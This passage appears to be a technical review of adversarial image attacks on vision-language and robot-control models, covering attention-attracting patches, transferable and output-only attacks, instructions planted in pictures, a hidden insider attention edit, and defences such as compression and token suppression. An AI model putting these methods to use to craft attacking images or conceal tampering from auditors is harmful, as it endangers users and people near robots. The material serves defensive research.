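The gaze heads chosen on photographs can steer the answer somewhat, but the model doesn't need them for the naming task. This would explain how redirection can succeed in a model that tolerates noise. 100 heads reading the same region can supply enough information to change the answer, but the model gets the information it needs through other heads when these are blocked or their attention is random.

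Blocking the attention heads chosen by the words of the request lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while blocking random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Each of the two chosen sets scored higher than all 250 random sets, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

Steering was much less specific. None of the 12 sets of heads Kadir and Sonntag tested steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. A negative score means that pointing the heads at the correct photograph made the correct letter less likely than pointing them at a wrong one. A bias this strong may disrupt the heads as well as redirect them, and Kadir and Sonntag limit their conclusion to this strength.

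This weakens the comparison behind the 83.1% redirection rate on comics, because its main control was a single random set of 100 heads, and another random set might have done much better than that set's 14.6%. But the model gave an open description in the comic test, while the grid test required one correct letter, so the gaze heads may still have an advantage on comics. Repeating the comic test with many random sets from the same layers would show how large any advantage is.

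## Images altered to attract attention, and defences against them

A user of a hosted model can't edit its attention weights, but may be able to shift them by altering a picture. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) measured a large shift of this kind in a model that controls a robot. A patch covering 3.5% of the image tokens from the robot's wrist camera received 28% to 33% of the attention from the target object's name to that camera's picture. Without the patch, the same area received 1.7%. The robot completed the task without the patch but failed with it.

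### Two kinds of attacker

An outside attacker controls only the image, which may be a file a user uploads, a picture on a web page the model reads, or an object in front of a camera. The operator can check the image for signs of the attack.

An attacker can use an altered image without access to the model's internals, but usually needs some access to work out which pixels to change. For a hosted model, the attacker has to choose the pixels using other models or the answers that the service returns.

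Someone who runs or modifies the model can change its attention directly, as in the gaze-head edit. Inspecting the image would not reveal this edit, nor would comparing the model's parameters with the published ones. An auditor would have to inspect the software that runs the model, or give the same input to a trusted copy and compare the answers.

An insider could also retrain the model. Tae and Lee contrast their patch with another team's attack, FlowHijack, which alters a robot-control model during training so that a certain pattern later triggers behaviour the attacker chose. This changes the model's parameters, so comparing them with a clean copy could expose the tampering. The other attacks in this section come from outsiders. Defences that clean up the picture can help against those attacks, but not against someone who edits attention after the model has received the picture.

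### A patch in a robot's camera view

Tae and Lee tested π0 and its successor, π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements instead of text. The models controlled a simulated robot on tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, such as putting a bowl on a plate.

For π0, the patch filled about 2% of the wrist camera's image. Tae and Lee made it using images from only one suite, then used it unchanged on all four suites. The π0.5 patch had four times the area. The table compares how many otherwise successful tasks failed with the patch and with a random pattern of the same size.

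| | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with no patch | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Completed tasks lost to a random pattern | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Completed tasks lost to the crafted patch | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Covering up part of the view therefore explains very little of the failure. In five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps. It normally closed at around step 46, when it had reached the bowl. The arm still moved about 41 cm on average, but its closest distance to the object averaged 19 cm.

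The attention figures come from one task, in which π0 had to pick up a black bowl. Tae and Lee averaged the attention from the word "bowl" over all layers and heads, at three early moments of a failed run. The patch area, about nine of the wrist camera's 256 tokens, received 16 to 19 times as much of this attention as it did without the patch. The percentages cover only attention within that camera's image, so they don't show the patch's share of the word's total attention. Tae and Lee did not measure attention with a random pattern in view, or report how often the shift occurred in other failed tasks.

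They also did not test on a physical robot. They pasted the patch into the camera image at a fixed position, whereas a real sticker would look different as the light and camera angle changed.

### JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG compression discards fine detail from a picture, and may discard the detail that makes a patch work. Tae and Lee compressed the camera pictures at five quality settings, where a lower number means stronger compression. At settings of 75 and above, the patch still made 75% to 100% of otherwise successful tasks fail in two task suites and 38% to 94% in a third. At 50 and below, it made at most 12% fail in those three suites. In the fourth suite, called Long, this share stayed at 16% to 21% even under the strongest compression.

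Compression can also make the robot worse at its ordinary work. Tae and Lee report that with compression and no patch, success rates ranged from 71% to 100%, and they conclude that compression did not simply break the robot. But without compression, the success rate was at least 87% in every suite, so at least one compression setting lowered it by 16 points or more in some suite.

Compression is a weaker defence against an attacker who expects it. At a quality setting of 50, a patch made without compression in mind caused 2% of otherwise successful tasks to fail, while one designed to survive compression caused 28.7% to fail. The higher rate is still far below the near-total failure without compression, but it is too high for a robot working near people.

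### OpenVLA and the effect of random noise

An earlier study, *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), found a similar shift of attention in OpenVLA, a robot-control model with one camera. The researchers used patches covering about 5% of the picture. They also trained the model's image encoder to produce the same features for a patched picture as for the original. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, each with 500 runs repeated three times.

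| In the camera's view | Original OpenVLA | With the retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise patch | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Crafted patch | 100.0% | 65.8% |

Retraining almost removed the effect of random noise and lowered the score by only 1.5 points when there was no patch. It was much less effective against the crafted patch. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches for the retrained encoder, so an attacker who did so might cause more failures.

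Xu and colleagues show attention maps for three words of the instruction in the model's first and last layers, with the patch in the top left corner of the image. Without a patch, the words attended to the robot arm and the relevant objects. The crafted patch concentrated their attention on the corner in both layers, while random noise left it largely unchanged. The paper gives no numbers for these shifts, which makes them hard to compare with the shift in π0.

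The crafted patch made OpenVLA fail every task, but π0 seemed more robust in the same study, where its failure rate rose from 14.7% to 46.1% with a patch in each camera's view. Xu and colleagues suggested that several camera views and more varied training images might protect it. Tae and Lee then made π0 fail almost every task with a smaller patch that appeared in only one camera's view. π0's lower failure rate in the earlier study was therefore due more to the limits of that attack than to the strength of the model.

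### Transfer to other models

A patch that works on one model often fails on another. Tae and Lee tested a patch made for π0 on π0.5. At its original size, the patch caused 0.4% of otherwise successful tasks to fail, and at a larger size it caused 8.9% to fail. A random pattern of the larger size caused 6.5% to fail, so the crafted patch had almost no additional effect. In the other direction, a patch made for π0.5 caused 24.7% of π0's otherwise successful tasks to fail.

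Xu and colleagues tried an easier transfer, from a general model to a version of the same model fine-tuned for the LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA failed in 75% of runs, compared with 47% with random noise. π0 failed in 24%, compared with 19% with random noise.

Attacks that spread small changes over a picture can transfer better between models that write text. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) present one such method, SAGA, in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. SAGA uses an attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B to choose where to alter a picture, and needs no access to the internals of the model under attack. They altered 1,000 pictures and asked ten models to describe them. An attack succeeded if another language model rated the description's similarity to a text about a different scene above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

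The success rate ranged from 25% for Gemma 3 4B to 68% for GPT-4.1. It was 35% for Gemini 3 Pro and 42% for GPT-5 mini. All the hosted models tested are now older than the leading ones. Many of the successes were loose matches. When a match required a similarity above 0.8, average success on four of the models fell from 49% to 19%.

The attention map contributed little to this success. Kwak and colleagues repeated the attack on two models, targeting high-attention, random or low-attention regions.

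| Regions altered | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 51.8% | 64.8% |
| Random | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 60.5% |

Choosing regions by attention added between 1.9 and 5.6 points. The attack would have kept most of its success without using attention.

JPEG compression was also much less effective against SAGA than against the robot patch. SAGA's average success rate on the four models fell from 49% to 45%, and it was 53% when Kwak and colleagues prepared the pictures to withstand such changes. The difference from the robot results may be due to the strength of the compression as well as the kind of attack. DPS, a defence designed for vision-language models, reduced SAGA's success rate to 24%, or 37% with prepared pictures.

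### Transfer to other questions

An attacker who alters a picture on a website can't know what a user will ask about it. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one altered picture could make a model give the same reply to different questions. They had full access to each model. A reply counted as a success only if it matched the attacker's text exactly. The table averages the results over replies of several lengths.

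| Question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used to make the picture | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| A similar one | 86.0% | 97.1% | 79.0% |
| An unrelated one | 67.4% | 95.7% | 66.2% |
| An unrelated one, best of three earlier methods | 23.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The new method increases the reply's attention to the image relative to the text. When Wang and colleagues left this part out, success for one particular reply in InternVL-2.5 stayed at 100% on the original question but fell from 99.6% to 14.0% on unrelated questions. The extra attention was therefore not needed for the original question, but it made the reply depend much less on which question was asked.

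They had also noticed this pattern in ordinary attacks. When an altered picture still worked with a new question, the reply's attention stayed mostly on the image, but more of it went back to the text when the attack failed. This differs from the robot patch because attention shifts from the text to the image as a whole, and no particular patch has to attract it.

### Attackers who see only outputs

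An attacker who uses a hosted model may see only its answers, not its probabilities or attention maps. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* that such an attacker can still change what the model writes. They located the sensitive parts of a picture by masking one cell at a time, as in occlusion, and then altered up to four of its 49 cells.

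In four models with public weights, the attack raised the similarity between the answer and the attacker's text from 0.37–0.52 to 0.80–0.88. Similarity reached 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.77 for Claude 3.5, both much older than today's models, but Ai and colleagues don't give the similarity before the attack for these two. These scores are not flip rates, so they don't measure what share of answers became wrong.

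Choosing sensitive cells helped, since altering cells in random order gave similarities of only 0.67 to 0.74. But what the attacker put in the chosen cells affected the answers much more than the loss of the original content. Blanking those cells gave answers with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 to the originals, compared with about 0.55 after the attack.

Ai and colleagues describe the sensitive cells as places the model attends to, but they never measured attention. The comparison by Kwak and colleagues suggests that the sensitive cells may not be the ones the model attends to. Ai and colleagues also report that an attack takes about 150 queries, although the procedure they describe seems to need many thousands. The number of queries matters because a service may try to detect attackers by their long runs of nearly identical pictures.

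Simple defences weakened the attack but did not stop it. On one set of photographs, the similarity to the attacker's text was 0.83 to 0.86 without a defence, about 0.75 with JPEG compression, and 0.71 to 0.73 with the most effective of the four defences in that test.

### Cause or side effect

The robot's failure coincided with the shift in attention, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Tae and Lee did not design their patch to attract attention, and examined attention only afterwards. The patch also changes the values that attention heads copy, so it could disrupt the robot's movements even if the word "bowl" did not attend to it.

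The bowl lost attention to the patch, but the average loss looks too small to explain the robot's failure rate of nearly 100% by itself. If the patch takes 30% of the attention within the picture, the share left for the other tokens falls from 98.3% to 70%, so on average they keep about 71% of their previous weight. Some heads may have lost the bowl almost completely, which an average over all heads would hide.

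Two other results show that an altered picture can harm a model's performance without attracting attention. Random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%, although its attention maps hardly changed. The maps cover only a few words and two layers, so this comparison is imperfect. In the SAGA study, Kwak and colleagues altered the tenth of the picture that received the most attention in Qwen3-VL-8B. That region's share of the attention then fell from about 39% to 20%.

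The best evidence that attention plays a causal role is the Attention Hijacking experiment, where leaving out the attention component removed most of the attack's success on unrelated questions. But the images made with and without that component may also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not change a model's attention while keeping the image the same.

Restoring attention in the robot model would be a more direct test. A researcher could run the model on each camera picture with and without the patch, and save each run's attention weights and value vectors. They could then combine the weights from one run with the values from the other, for every token that attends to the image.

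| Attention weights | Values | What it would mean if the robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| With the patch | Without the patch | Shifting attention is enough to cause the failure |
| Without the patch | With the patch | The patch does harm without attracting extra attention |

If the robot completed its task in both cases, the failure would require both the shift in attention and the patch's content. Restoring only the attention of the word "bowl" would be a weaker test, because the patch could still affect the movements through other tokens. The researcher would also have to make the same swaps with an ordinary object in place of the patch, to check that mixing two runs doesn't by itself make the robot fail.

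Neither Tae and Lee nor Xu and colleagues ran such a test. High attention to a patch may help to locate it, but without that test we can't assume that moving attention back to the target object would make the robot safe.

### Ranking image tokens by gradient

A defence can avoid this uncertainty by looking for the tokens that affect the output, whether or not they receive much attention. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pictures carrying planted instructions. These pictures look almost normal to a person, but small changes to the pixels make the model write what the attacker has chosen. In one case, a user asked for multiplication exercises and the model recommended a download from a malicious website.

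Zhang and colleagues first set groups of neighbouring image tokens to zero in Qwen2-VL-7B. The planted instruction still worked after they zeroed most groups, but its success rate fell sharply when they zeroed a few narrow ones. The attack therefore depended on a small part of the image, even when the attacker had altered the whole picture.

Testing every group would be too slow for ordinary use. Their defence instead gives each token a score from one forward pass and one backward pass through the model:

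$$s_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert \right\rVert$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector of image token $j$, and $h_1$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. The double bars mean a vector's length. The score is high if a small change to the token would change the length of $h_1$ a lot. The defence sets the 5% of tokens with the highest scores to zero before the model answers. For the street photograph, which has 1,024 tokens, that would remove about 51.

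This method edits the tokens' contents, and the model still computes attention weights as usual. It requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it.

### How well token suppression works

The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded, averaged over five kinds of attack. DiffPure, an older defence, uses an image generator to redraw the picture without the attacker's changes.

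| Model | No defence | Token suppression | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

On a second group of attacks against Qwen2-VL, token suppression reduced the attacks' success rate to 5.5% or less in all but one setting, where it fell from 48.2% to 13.6%. DiffPure did slightly better against the attacks but often garbled text in the image. In one example, the model with DiffPure gave the total price of two bottles of wine as $233.98 instead of $249.98, while the model with token suppression answered correctly.

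The defence is weaker when the planted reply starts with the same word as the normal one. The attack succeeded in 24.6% of these cases, compared with 0.9% when the first words differed. If both replies begin with "The", for instance, it is hard to tell from the first word which one the model will write. Zhang and colleagues use the length of $h_1$ partly for this reason, but a score based on the first word's probability did only somewhat worse, at 30.9%.

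They also give a proof that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the whole planted reply would. The proof assumes that this gradient, taken with respect to $h_1$, points along $h_1$, and there is no obvious reason for this to be true. The 24.6% success rate suggests that the score misses some important tokens in practice.

Setting a token to zero at the input might not remove the planted signal in newer models such as Qwen3-VL, where encoder features also enter after the input. Zhang and colleagues did not test the defence on this kind of model or on robots. The patch in π0's view covered 3.5% of the camera's tokens, less than the 5% that the defence removes, but the score would need a new definition because π0 produces movements and has no first word.

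### The cost to normal answers

The defence increased average response time only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, compared with 7.22 seconds for DiffPure. Memory use rose from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB.

It reduces accuracy more than the paper's main text suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe virtually no loss there, but their appendix shows that the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny details in large pictures, fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Both losses are nearly 9% of the original score.

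The defence does not first check whether a picture is dangerous, so it removes 5% of the tokens from harmless pictures too. If attacks are rare, almost everyone affected is an ordinary user. An operator that can tell where pictures came from could limit the defence to those from untrusted sources, such as web pages.

### Attackers who know the defence

Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker with full knowledge of it. They used different pictures, intended to make Qwen2-VL ignore its safety training, so the results may not carry over exactly to planted instructions. The table gives the attack's success rate for two limits on how much it could change each pixel.

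| Limit on pixel changes | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 82.7% | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| Larger | 68.2% | 0.0% | 31.8% |

The last column gives results for the better of two ways an attacker could prepare for the defence; a third way never produced a working attack. With the larger limit, the prepared attacker kept nearly half of the success rate achieved without a defence. An operator who relied on the figures for unaware attackers would greatly underestimate the risk. Even the higher figures may be too low, because they come from the defence's own designers, and another team might find a better way around the defence.
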